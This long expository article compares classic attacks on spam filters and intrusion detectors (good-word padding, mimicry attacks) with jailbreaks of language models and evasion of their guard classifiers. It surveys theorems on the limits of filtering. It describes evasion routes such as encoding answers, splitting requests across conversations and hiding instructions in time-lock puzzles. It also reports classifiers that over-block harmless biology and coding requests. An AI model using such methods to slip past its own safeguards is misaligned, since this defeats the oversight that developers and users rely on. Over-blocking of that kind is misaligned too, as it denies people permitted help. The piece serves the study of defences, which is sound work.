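# Spam-filter and intrusion-detector evasion as a precedent for jailbreaks and moderation-filter evasion

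## What filters do and what it means to evade them

In computer security, a filter is a program that examines incoming material and allows or blocks it. E-mail providers use filters against spam, system administrators use them to detect break-ins, social platforms run them on posts, and AI companies put them around language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these filters learn from examples, because nobody can write a full list of what to block. Learned filters make mistakes, and people exploit them. Security researchers call this evasion. The attacker changes an input so that an already trained filter misjudges it, without altering the filter itself. In the early 2000s, spammers padded their messages with innocent words to get past filters, and people now disguise harmful requests so that a chatbot will answer them.

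Both groups must disguise their input without losing the payload, which is the part that does what the attacker wants (the sales pitch, the intrusion, the harmful request). If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until it reads like a note from a colleague, it will be delivered but won't sell anything, because the sales pitch is gone.

### A score and a threshold

Nearly all of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, here allowed and disallowed. A classifier usually works in two steps. It computes a number, the score, for how strongly the input resembles the unwanted kind, and then compares the score with a cut-off, the threshold. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote out the arithmetic for the naive Bayes filter, the most popular spam filter of the time. During training the filter counts how often each word turns up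 in spam and how often in legitimate mail. For a new message with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, mostly words, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. This is not true of real language, but it lets the filter score a message by adding these terms together.

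Because the filter adds up word scores, a sender can offset a spam-like word by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the threshold is zero, and only one word in a message affects its score. That word is ten times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail, so it adds log 10, about 2.3, and the filter blocks the message. If the sender appends two words that are each four times as frequent in legitimate mail as in spam, the score falls by about 2.8, to roughly −0.5, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. This is called a good-word attack, and Lowd and Meek found filters trained on Hotmail users' mail "extremely vulnerable" to it.

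Setting a filter's threshold means balancing false positives, which are harmless inputs that the filter blocks, against misses, or false negatives, which are unwanted inputs that it lets through. If the scores stay the same, lowering the threshold generally stops more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, and raising it does the reverse. The threshold also determines how much an attacker must disguise a message. Lowd and Meek ran their main tests with the filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, a figure inflated by users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried a more lenient 5%, the filters were easier to fool.

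Some filters have two thresholds. SpamBayes, a free spam filter, gives each message a score from 0 to 1. By default it treats anything up to 0.15 as legitimate, anything above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure". The middle band reduces the trade-off between missing spam and blocking legitimate mail but doesn't remove it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) points out that people rarely if ever look in the spam folder, so a legitimate message marked as spam may never be read. Marking it unsure is nearly as bad for the user, according to the paper.

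False positives matter more when the unwanted material is rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a million prompts would contain 400 cases, and a filter that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 25 for every real case. Developers therefore now work to very strict limits. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of filters around Anthropic's Claude models so that the filters refused 0.1% of a sample of chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

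Adjusting a detector's threshold cannot fix a score that separates attacks from harmless prompts poorly. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) compared several detectors of disguised chatbot prompts. One public detector missed only 5% of the attacks but flagged 72% of the harmless prompts, even with its threshold already at 0.98. The best detector developed in the paper flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts and missed 22% of the attacks.

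To reduce both errors at once, a developer has to change the scores, which usually means retraining. Anthropic did this in 2026 for its Claude Fable 5 model, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content, and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic accepted a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

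### Four filters and their readers

A statistical spam filter classifies a message by its words and some features of its header. The payload that spammers try to get past the filter is a sales pitch. It must be legible at a glance because the person who receives it has no reason to make an effort. "Vi@gra" met that condition because people could easily read it despite the misspelling.

A host-based intrusion detector monitors the system calls that programs on one machine make, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or use the network. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes the standard design. While the machine is free of attack, the detector records every run of six consecutive calls that its programs make. Later, it counts any new runs that are not in that record. A mail program that suddenly writes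 to a file, opens a network port and starts a new process will produce several. Unlike the spam filter, this detector learns only from normal behavior, without examples of attacks. The attacker is an intruder who has already taken control of a program, often without making any system call, and the payload is whatever harm comes next, such as a back door in the password file. The final reader is the operating system, which carries out the calls literally.

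A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels content as allowed or disallowed on a platform. Markov and colleagues built one that covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI's guide to the current version, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories, each scored from 0 to 1. In the guide's example, the classifier gives a single frame from a war film a score of 0.86 for violence and flags it. The platform decides whether a war film is acceptable, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. The attackers are users who want to post forbidden material, and when the classifier misses it, other users are exposed to it, as *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) notes. Platforms rely heavily on such software. The same paper cites Meta's report that AI detects more than 90% of the violating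 content removed from Facebook and Instagram.

A language model is more complicated because it has at least two defences. The first is refusal, the model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. The same model both refuses requests and writes answers, so there may be no separate score that an engineer can adjust. Refusal still produces both kinds of error, and OpenAI reports on how its GPT-6 Astra model handles unsafe requests and how well it avoids refusing harmless ones. Refusal is also a matter of degree. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks in tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

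Guard classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer, while Cunningham and colleagues use a classifier that judges the answer together with the request. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and when they flag a request, a less capable model may answer it instead.

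| System | What the filter examines | Attacker | Payload | Final reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Words and header of a message | Spammer | Sales pitch | The recipient |
| Host-based intrusion detector | Sequence of system calls | Intruder in control of a program | Harmful actions on the machine | The operating system |
| Moderation classifier | Posts, as text or images | User of the platform | Forbidden content | Other users |
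| Language model with refusals and guard classifiers | Requests, answers or both | The user | Harmful request | The model, then the attacker |

For a payload to work on a chatbot, the model must understand the disguised request well enough to answer it, and the attacker must be able to use the answer. An attacker who has persuaded a chatbot to answer in code is willing to decode the answer, whereas a spammer cannot expect recipients to solve a puzzle to find out what is for sale.

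### Poisoning and prompt injection

People often confuse evasion with two related things. One is poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a filter is trained on. Nelson and colleagues sent their test filter messages full of ordinary English words. The filter was then trained on those messages as spam, so it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and to filter out legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

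Data poisoning uses almost the same ingredients as a good-word attack, and if the owner retrains the filter on all incoming mail, a padded message can evade it today and distort it next week. Older writing on spam did not always distinguish evasion from poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses both corrupted training and word-padding as "poisoning". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists evasion and data poisoning separately. For evasion, NIST has used the example of stray road markings that steer a driverless car towards oncoming traffic without any change to the car's training.

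The other confusion is between jailbreaks and prompt injections of language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if a single strategy works on most of the harmful questions in a domain. A prompt injection consists of instructions planted in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page it has to summarise or an e-mail it has to sort. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. Willison's definition, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt.

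The line between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not perfectly clean. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that makes a model treat the attacker's content as instructions, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for the planted kind. In its scheme a jailbreak can be a type of injection or its goal. The practical difference is who gets hurt. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants the answer, while in a planted injection the user is usually the victim and may never see the instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to make them presentable to a human reader. The old spam problem is therefore much closer to jailbreaks than to injections.

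### From spam to chatbots

Naive Bayes spam filters date from 1998. In 2002 Wagner and Soto introduced the mimicry attack, in which an intruder arranges harmful system calls to look like the normal program's behaviour. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming and, separately, Wittel and Wu explored adding "good words", those typical of legitimate mail, to spam. Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it took to evade a filter in 2005. *Adversarial Learning*, a poster they presented that year, already treated spam filtering and intrusion detection as one problem, classification against an adversary who wants to avoid detection. Attention then moved to images, and in 2013 and 2014 several groups showed that small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Chatbot jailbreaks spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among the best known were the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which were written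 in ordinary language and shared on forums such as Reddit.

We can learn much about jailbreaks and moderation-filter evasion from older attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors only if the reasons those attacks worked still apply. Good-word attacks worked because the spam filter added up a separate weight for each word, so words typical of legitimate mail could offset suspicious ones. A guard classifier built from a language model does not simply add up words, so experiments are needed to find out how far harmless text dilutes harmful text. Mimicry attacks worked for a more general reason. The intrusion detector recorded which system calls a program made and in what order, but usually ignored their arguments, so an intruder could change the recorded sequence and still do the same harm. The same weakness exists wherever a filter and the final reader respond to different features of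 the same input.

The results also have to be comparable, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Position* that they are. They argue that attacks in spam and image research had a clear goal, simple limits and an easy measure of success. For jailbreaks, "harmful" has no formal definition and there is no limit on the inputs an attacker may try. Researchers often use another language model to judge success, and many of these automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal, even a harmless one. A good-word attack leaves the spammer's pitch unaltered, so getting past the filter also delivers the payload, whereas a chatbot's answer to a disguised request may be garbled or useless. The spam and intrusion results are therefore most useful alongside newer studies that check whether the payload survived and report how many harmless inputs the filter blocked.

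## Theory: when an input can pass a filter and still do harm

Wagner and Soto stated the attacker's problem in a form that fits any filter. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the filter accepts, and let $M$ be the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's goal. Evasion is possible exactly when at least one input belongs to both sets:

$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

Taken alone, this is close to a truism, but it is useful because it separates $A$, which the defender controls, from $M$, which the defender usually does not. The defender wants to shrink $A$ but must keep the legitimate inputs in it. The size of $M$ depends on how many ways there are to do the same harm. If a spammer could sell a product with only one exact text, $M$ would have a single member and one rule would block it.

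### Searching for the overlap

Wagner and Soto could compute both sets for the intrusion detector they studied. A smaller detector, which checks pairs of system calls instead of runs of six, shows how this works. Suppose a program normally opens a file, reads, writes, closes the file and starts again. The detector has then recorded four pairs: open-read, read-write, write-close and close-open. An intruder who controls the program wants to open a file and write to it. The sequence "open, write" raises an alarm because open-write is not a recorded pair. Adding a read between the two calls avoids the alarm, since open-read and read-write are both recorded. The intruder can ignore the data the read returns, and the write still does the same harm.

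Wagner and Soto call a step like this read a no-op, meaning a call that makes no difference to the attack. They found that nearly every system call can serve as one, since detectors of the time did not check whether a call had succeeded. If the attack needs the calls $m_1, \dots, m_n$ in that order, and $N$ is the set of available no-ops, then $M$ contains every sequence of the form

$$N^* \, m_1 \, N^* \, m_2 \, N^* \cdots N^* \, m_n \, N^*$$

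where $N^*$ stands for any number of no-ops, including none.

Sets that fit such a pattern are called regular languages. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise them by reading one symbol at a time. $A$ is regular too, because the detector only has to store the last few calls. To find an overlap, a search runs the two machines side by side and checks whether the attack can finish before the detector raises an alarm. In the toy case the detector has five states (one for each possible last call, plus the alarm) and the attack has three (nothing done, file opened, file written), so there are at most 15 combinations to explore. Starting just after a close, the search follows open and then write, which raises the alarm. It backs up to open and follows read and then write, which completes the attack. The number of combinations is at most the product of the two machines' sizes, so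 the search stays manageable. Wagner and Soto's real search covered tens of thousands of combinations in less than a second.

Some detectors tolerate a few unfamiliar runs before they raise an alarm. The same method works on them if the analyst adds a counter to the detector's state machine. A limit of six mismatches multiplies the number of states by seven, and applying that limit to the last 20 runs multiplies it by 60,460. This tolerance can only enlarge $A$, so it never hurts the intruder.

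The search covers only the version of $M$ that the analyst wrote down. In the 2002 experiment, it found no overlap until Wagner and Soto reworked the attack by hand to do similar damage with other calls. An empty result therefore rules out only the listed variants, and the intruder may still reach the goal another way.

The speed also depends on the sets being simple. Wagner and Soto note that the search would still be fast if one of them were a context-free language, a richer kind that can require nested brackets to match. If both are context-free, no algorithm can always tell whether they overlap.

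A defender who finds an overlap can try to shrink $A$. In the toy case, deleting the pair read-write from the record stops the attack, because no accepted sequence can then reach a write. But the detector then raises an alarm whenever the program writes to a file normally. In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) made this objection to the whole line of research prompted by mimicry attacks. (Somayaji had helped build the detector that Wagner and Soto evaded.) A detector monitors only a few features of what a program does, so it will always accept some unsafe states. If it monitors more features, it accepts fewer unsafe states, but a detector that learns from examples then needs more training and tends to raise more false alarms. Other designers derived the accepted set from the program's own code. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but the detector then accepts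 anything the code allows, including a hidden back door.

Inoue and Somayaji also reviewed the attacks in the first paper on system-call detection and judged that an intruder could reasonably have turned only one of them into a mimicry attack. Most of the others misused features the programs already had, and so gave the intruder no control over the sequence of calls. They concluded that resistance to mimicry was not worth a loss of precision or coverage elsewhere, and pointed out that firewalls and virus scanners are useful even though determined attackers get around them. This is a fair point about priorities, but intruders choose their methods, and a detector that stops everything except mimicry gives them a reason to learn it.

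### The price of getting under a threshold

A naive Bayes spam filter adds up a log-odds weight for each word, so the overlap between messages that pass and messages that do harm is easy to find. Suppose a spam message scores 2.5, the threshold is 1.0, and each innocent word the spammer adds contributes −0.4. Three such words lower the score to 1.3, which the filter still blocks, but a fourth lowers it to 0.9 and the message passes.

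Almost any message can pass such a filter if the sender adds enough innocent words and the reader tolerates them. $A \cap M$ is rarely empty, so what matters is how hard it is to reach. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game in which both sides have costs and gains.

The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. If $U(\text{block}, \text{legit})$ is the value to the owner of blocking a legitimate message, and so on for the other cases, the best threshold for the log-odds score is

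$$\log \frac{U(\text{pass}, \text{legit}) - U(\text{block}, \text{legit})}{U(\text{block}, \text{spam}) - U(\text{pass}, \text{spam})}$$

Dalvi and colleagues gave every correct decision a value of 1 and every missed spam message a value of −1. If blocking a legitimate message is worth −10, the threshold is log(11/2), or about 1.7. If it is worth −1,000, the threshold rises to about 6.2. An owner who worries more about false positives therefore makes the spammer's job easier. With padding words worth −0.4 each, the spammer needs about eleven fewer of them at the higher threshold.

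In the paper's model, each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who gains if the message is delivered. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get the message through, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose each added word costs 1 and the spammer in the example needs four words to pass the filter. If delivery is worth 20, the spammer adds them and gains 16. If delivery is worth only 3, the spammer does better to leave the message unchanged and let the filter block it. A filter in this model can therefore stop spam without emptying $A \cap M$, as long as every message in the overlap costs the spammer more to produce than its delivery is worth.

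Finding the disguise for a spam message that takes the least effort is hard in general, because it is equivalent to the knapsack problem, though rounding the weights makes it tractable. When every added word takes the same effort, the spammer can simply start with the words the filter most strongly associates with legitimate mail.

Dalvi and colleagues then designed a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. A spammer who changes no more than necessary produces messages that barely pass. The padded message in the example scores 0.9, but without any one of its four added words it would score 1.3 and fail. A genuine message that contained the same words and scored 0.2 would still pass without any one of them, so minimal padding could not have produced it. For each incoming message, the new filter finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, adds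 up their probabilities, and uses the total when estimating how likely spam is to look like this.

One experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for a false positive set at 10, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the simulated spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. This result overstates the new filter's strength because the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer adapted as if the filter were still the ordinary kind. A real spammer could depart from that strategy by adding a few extra words.

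The two sides never settled into stable strategies when the researchers kept the game running. The spammer relearned the filter in every round, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that the filter began to count them against a message. The spammer dropped those words until they looked innocent again, then went back to using them. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists in a restricted version of the game, where each change either carries a fixed penalty or is impossible. However, the players would need to know the probability of every possible message to compute it. The researchers left open whether the general game has a stable solution.

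### Learning the price by trial

Lowd and Meek objected that spammers do not have perfect knowledge of a filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, the attacker starts with only one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, but can submit test messages and see the verdicts. A spammer can run these tests by opening an account behind the filter. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it loses some of its value. Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages the attacker needs to find one that passes with close to the smallest possible loss. They treated an attack as feasible if this number is at most polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the data that describes the filter and the two starting messages.

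They proved that attacks are feasible in this sense against linear filters, which add up weights, as naive Bayes does. When features can take any numerical value, attackers can get as close to the lowest cost as they like. The best attack changes only the feature that moves the score most for its cost, which attackers can find by testing the features one at a time.

The guarantee is weaker for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. If every change counts equally, the attacker can find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal message. The method starts from a message that passes and undoes any unnecessary changes. It then tries to replace two changes with one. When neither step helps any more, the number of changes is within the bound. In the 2005 spam tests, the typical result was much closer to the minimum than the bound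 guarantees.

The yes-or-no result is surprising because it is hard to find out how such a filter works. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The attacker gets past the filter without learning this. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to filters whose accepted or blocked region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. The attacker can also evade these filters with only small changes to the input, without reconstructing the filter's boundary.

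Lowd and Meek also described a filter that resists evasion. It accepts only two of all possible inputs. An attacker who knows the less useful one can find the other only by a lucky guess or by a search that grows exponentially with the number of features. But the filter is secure only because it rejects almost everything, which would make e-mail or a chatbot unusable.

The theory assumes that an attacker can send test messages without consequence. In practice, a company that monitors its accounts can ban a user after a few dozen suspicious attempts, and a polynomial number of queries may be far more than that. The theory also assumes that the filter stays the same, and Lowd and Meek themselves asked whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a retrained one. A guard classifier built from a language model need not be linear or convex, so these theorems don't establish how hard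 it is to evade.

### What limits the attacker

Costs are one way to describe an attacker's limits. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) instead describes them as a set of rules, and sorts attacks by what the attacker may do to the input.

| Constraint | What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody can see the difference | No convincing case found |
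| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Produce anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools both a camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Produce anything that carries the payload | Spam, malware |
| No constraint | Produce anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

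Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on images, where well over fifty papers had tested defences against tiny changes to a picture that someone else had chosen. They could not find a real attacker who was restricted in this way. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues exempted older work on spam and malware, where researchers had usually described the attacker more realistically.

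Jailbreaks belong in the same category as spam because the request can take any form, provided that the model still understands it and gives a useful answer. A defence's success against tiny changes to images is therefore weak evidence that it will stop jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also resemble the pirated stream of the boxing match, whose viewers are on the pirate's side and will accept odd cropping or a thick border, much as a jailbreaker will accept an awkward answer.

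Gilmer and colleagues also asked who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a filter to recognise them. If the defender commits first, the filter must withstand whatever the attacker designs against it, which is much harder. They blamed confusion about who moves first for a series of published detectors that later attacks defeated. In spam, the two sides take turns. Companies often use statistical malware detectors that they know a determined attacker could fool, in places where few attackers have much reason to try.

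Even with the right row of the table, it is hard to say what $M$ contains for a language model. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers could agree on a limit to how much an attack may change a picture. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack, so an attack had to leave the picture looking much the same. A language model's harmful answer is harmful whatever the request looked like, so the request has no similar natural limit. Some inputs also fit the definition of a jailbreak without showing any weakness in the model. For instance, a user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, but will learn nothing from the result.

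Rando and colleagues add that jailbreaks are hard to search for and that success is hard to recognise. Text is made of separate symbols, so the methods that find the worst possible change to an image work poorly on it, and they report that people still find stronger attacks than automated search does. Even people have trouble recognising success, because someone without the right training cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Wagner and Soto could search everything that their pattern for $M$ described, whereas a failed search for jailbreaks covers a tiny and unknown part of $M$.

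Another difference is that in intrusion detection $M$ is fixed, because an operating system carries out a given call in a fixed, documented way. With a language model, a disguised request belongs to $M$ only if the model can understand it. A more capable replacement model may understand disguises that the old one could not, so $M$ can grow even if the filter stays the same. A guard built from the better model may understand them too, so experiments are needed to determine whether attackers or defenders gain.

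Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. These researchers argue that a classifier must be able to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, while a developer can forbid a language model from giving certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can break a harmful request into harmless questions. The argument for forbidding outputs has some force for narrow topics, because a filter can look for plain instructions for explosives without a general definition of harm, and it can look for them in the answer, where they have to appear. Filtering becomes difficult again when the answer is in code or spread over several conversations, and the formal results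 on filtering start from these cases.

### Proofs that filters have limits

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, began with programs, because language models write them. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always tell whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. No filter can therefore recognise every piece of malware that a model might write. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle against computer viruses as a sign that the problem is also hard in practice.

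Their main theorem does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose the model will rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and the filter sees only the finished answer and does not know the code. A forbidden text is just as harmful in code if the user can decode it, and every harmless-looking answer stands for a forbidden text in some code. A filter that has to block every answer that might be harmful in this way must therefore block everything, and the only consistent alternative is to permit everything. In Wagner and Soto's terms, $M$ contains every possible output, so any filter that accepts anything accepts a member of $M$.

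The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The model must apply the code without mistakes, and Glukhov and colleagues doubted that the models of 2023 could do so without tools for running programs. The proof also allows any possible code, including one that happens to turn a forbidden text into a polite e-mail. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, real attackers seldom know which outputs the filter permits, so they would have to use a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, and a filter can block all unreadable text if some false positives are acceptable. The theorem does not cover a filter that checks the request as well as the answer, as the newer classifier from Cunningham and colleagues does, because the user may have had to explain the code in the request.

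Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. A filter that sees one conversation at a time finds nothing to block. In principle, two permitted answers are enough, since a user could have the model spell out any text with them, one bit at a time. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who asks for the right letters in the right order, for example, must already have the text. Splitting a request therefore helps most when the parts are hard to make and easy to assemble. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

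A filter may also fail because it has too little time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that can query the model during training but cannot see its internal workings, and that must run faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles from cryptography, which are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve that nobody can shorten. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, and the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle. The paper proves that, if such puzzles exist and ordinary prompts are varied enough, no filter significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from harmless ones.

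Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof for the purpose, and they admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". The theorem shows that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect, but not that any existing chatbot is one of them. Two variants of the theorem cover even much slower filters, but they require a model that uses cryptographic keys to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived problems in cryptography tend to turn up in practice. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, through a flaw that had once seemed far-fetched.

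Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, they can construct a second model of about the same speed and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes a mismatch: the measure depends only on the answer, while the filter also receives the prompt and has to reject harmful prompts too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is about harm that is hard to see, such as a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain kinds of client, and has little bearing on a plain recipe for a weapon.

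From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be made safe. This conclusion is stronger than the theorems support, because they rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but not a filter that stops nearly all attacks on a particular one.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out when a perfect filter can exist, ignoring limits on computing time. They assume that the model can produce any finite string of text. A filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether an output breaks the rules. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can classify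 any string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then running the filter on the prompt and output, so the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could be fixed with a list of exceptions.

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show that filters are ineffective. It puts no lower limit on the average error rate, so a filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely. Many policies are decidable, including any list of banned phrases and any fixed set of forbidden outputs of limited length. This does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues, because their forbidden set depends on what the reader can decode. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule against harmful meanings or effects state the error rate it tolerates for a given kind of use and a given adversary.

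They also found that when a model acts through a computer, a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it can inspect every action before it happens and block it. The detector that Wagner and Soto evaded could not do this because it ignored the arguments of system calls.

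## Experiments on spam filters and intrusion detectors

In theory, an attacker can nearly always find an input that passes a filter and still does harm. Between 2002 and 2005, several researchers measured how much work this takes against particular filters. Some padded spam with innocent words, and others disguised a break-in as the normal behaviour of a file server.

### One advertisement in thousands of versions

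For *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took one short spam message advertising a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 random words to it. They made 1,000 versions at each length and ran them through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. The words came from a dictionary in one set of tests and, in the other, from a list of common English words with those typical of spam removed. They called padding "weak" if the spammer picks words blindly and "strong" if the spammer makes an educated guess about which words will help the message pass the filter.

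The educated guess worked much better against SpamBayes. With 100 common words added, the filter marked 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. Adding 100 dictionary words got none through, although the filter was unsure about 978, and adding 400 got 858 through. Even after Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original advertisement, 100 common words still got 735 versions past it.

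CRM114 caught every version, so the padding that defeated the other filter did not work against it. Adding common words pushed most of its scores further towards spam, perhaps because the random strings contained sequences of words that the filter had learned to associate with spam. Wittel and Wu said they would need to test more filters and more messages. Their thousands of versions all carried the same advertisement, so the results reflect variation in the padding and provide little evidence about spam in general.

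The dictionary result also conflicted with a test that John Graham-Cumming had presented earlier that year, in which adding random dictionary words failed to get spam past the filter. Wittel and Wu could only suggest that the filters had learned from different mail or scored messages differently.

### Guessing words and testing them

Lowd and Meek worked on a much larger scale. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a method popular for sorting texts by subject. Both add up a weight for each word, but they set the weights differently. Each filter could use just under 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject line and body.

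To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of legitimate mail and rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers that message's score by 1% of the amount needed to get it through. Adding any set of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter, and Lowd and Meek used the number of words in that set to measure how well an attack worked.

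In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words it treats as innocent. In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see which ones arrive.

The simplest passive attack, adding random dictionary words, made messages look more like spam on average. Adding 132 of these words raised a message's naive Bayes spam score by as much as the median spam message needed to lower it to get through. For the maximum-entropy filter, the equivalent increase took 555 words. Lowd and Meek adopted Graham-Cumming's explanation that most e-mail was by then spam and much of that spam already contained random words, so a random word had become a sign of spam. The same attack worked on Wittel and Wu's copy of SpamBayes, possibly because that filter had learned from a different and much smaller collection of mail.

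Words that are frequent in ordinary English did better. Lowd and Meek took lists of them from Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and messages posted to the discussion network Usenet in 1992. The Usenet list worked best, but a spammer still needed 898 words against naive Bayes and 845 against the maximum-entropy filter. Frequent words such as "the" are also frequent in spam, so each one is only weak evidence that a message is legitimate.

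The best passive attack corrected for this by choosing words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam. Spammers can easily get the spam they need for the comparison, and Lowd and Meek used a public archive. With this method, 112 words from the Reuters list were enough for naive Bayes, and 149 from the Usenet list were enough for the maximum-entropy filter.

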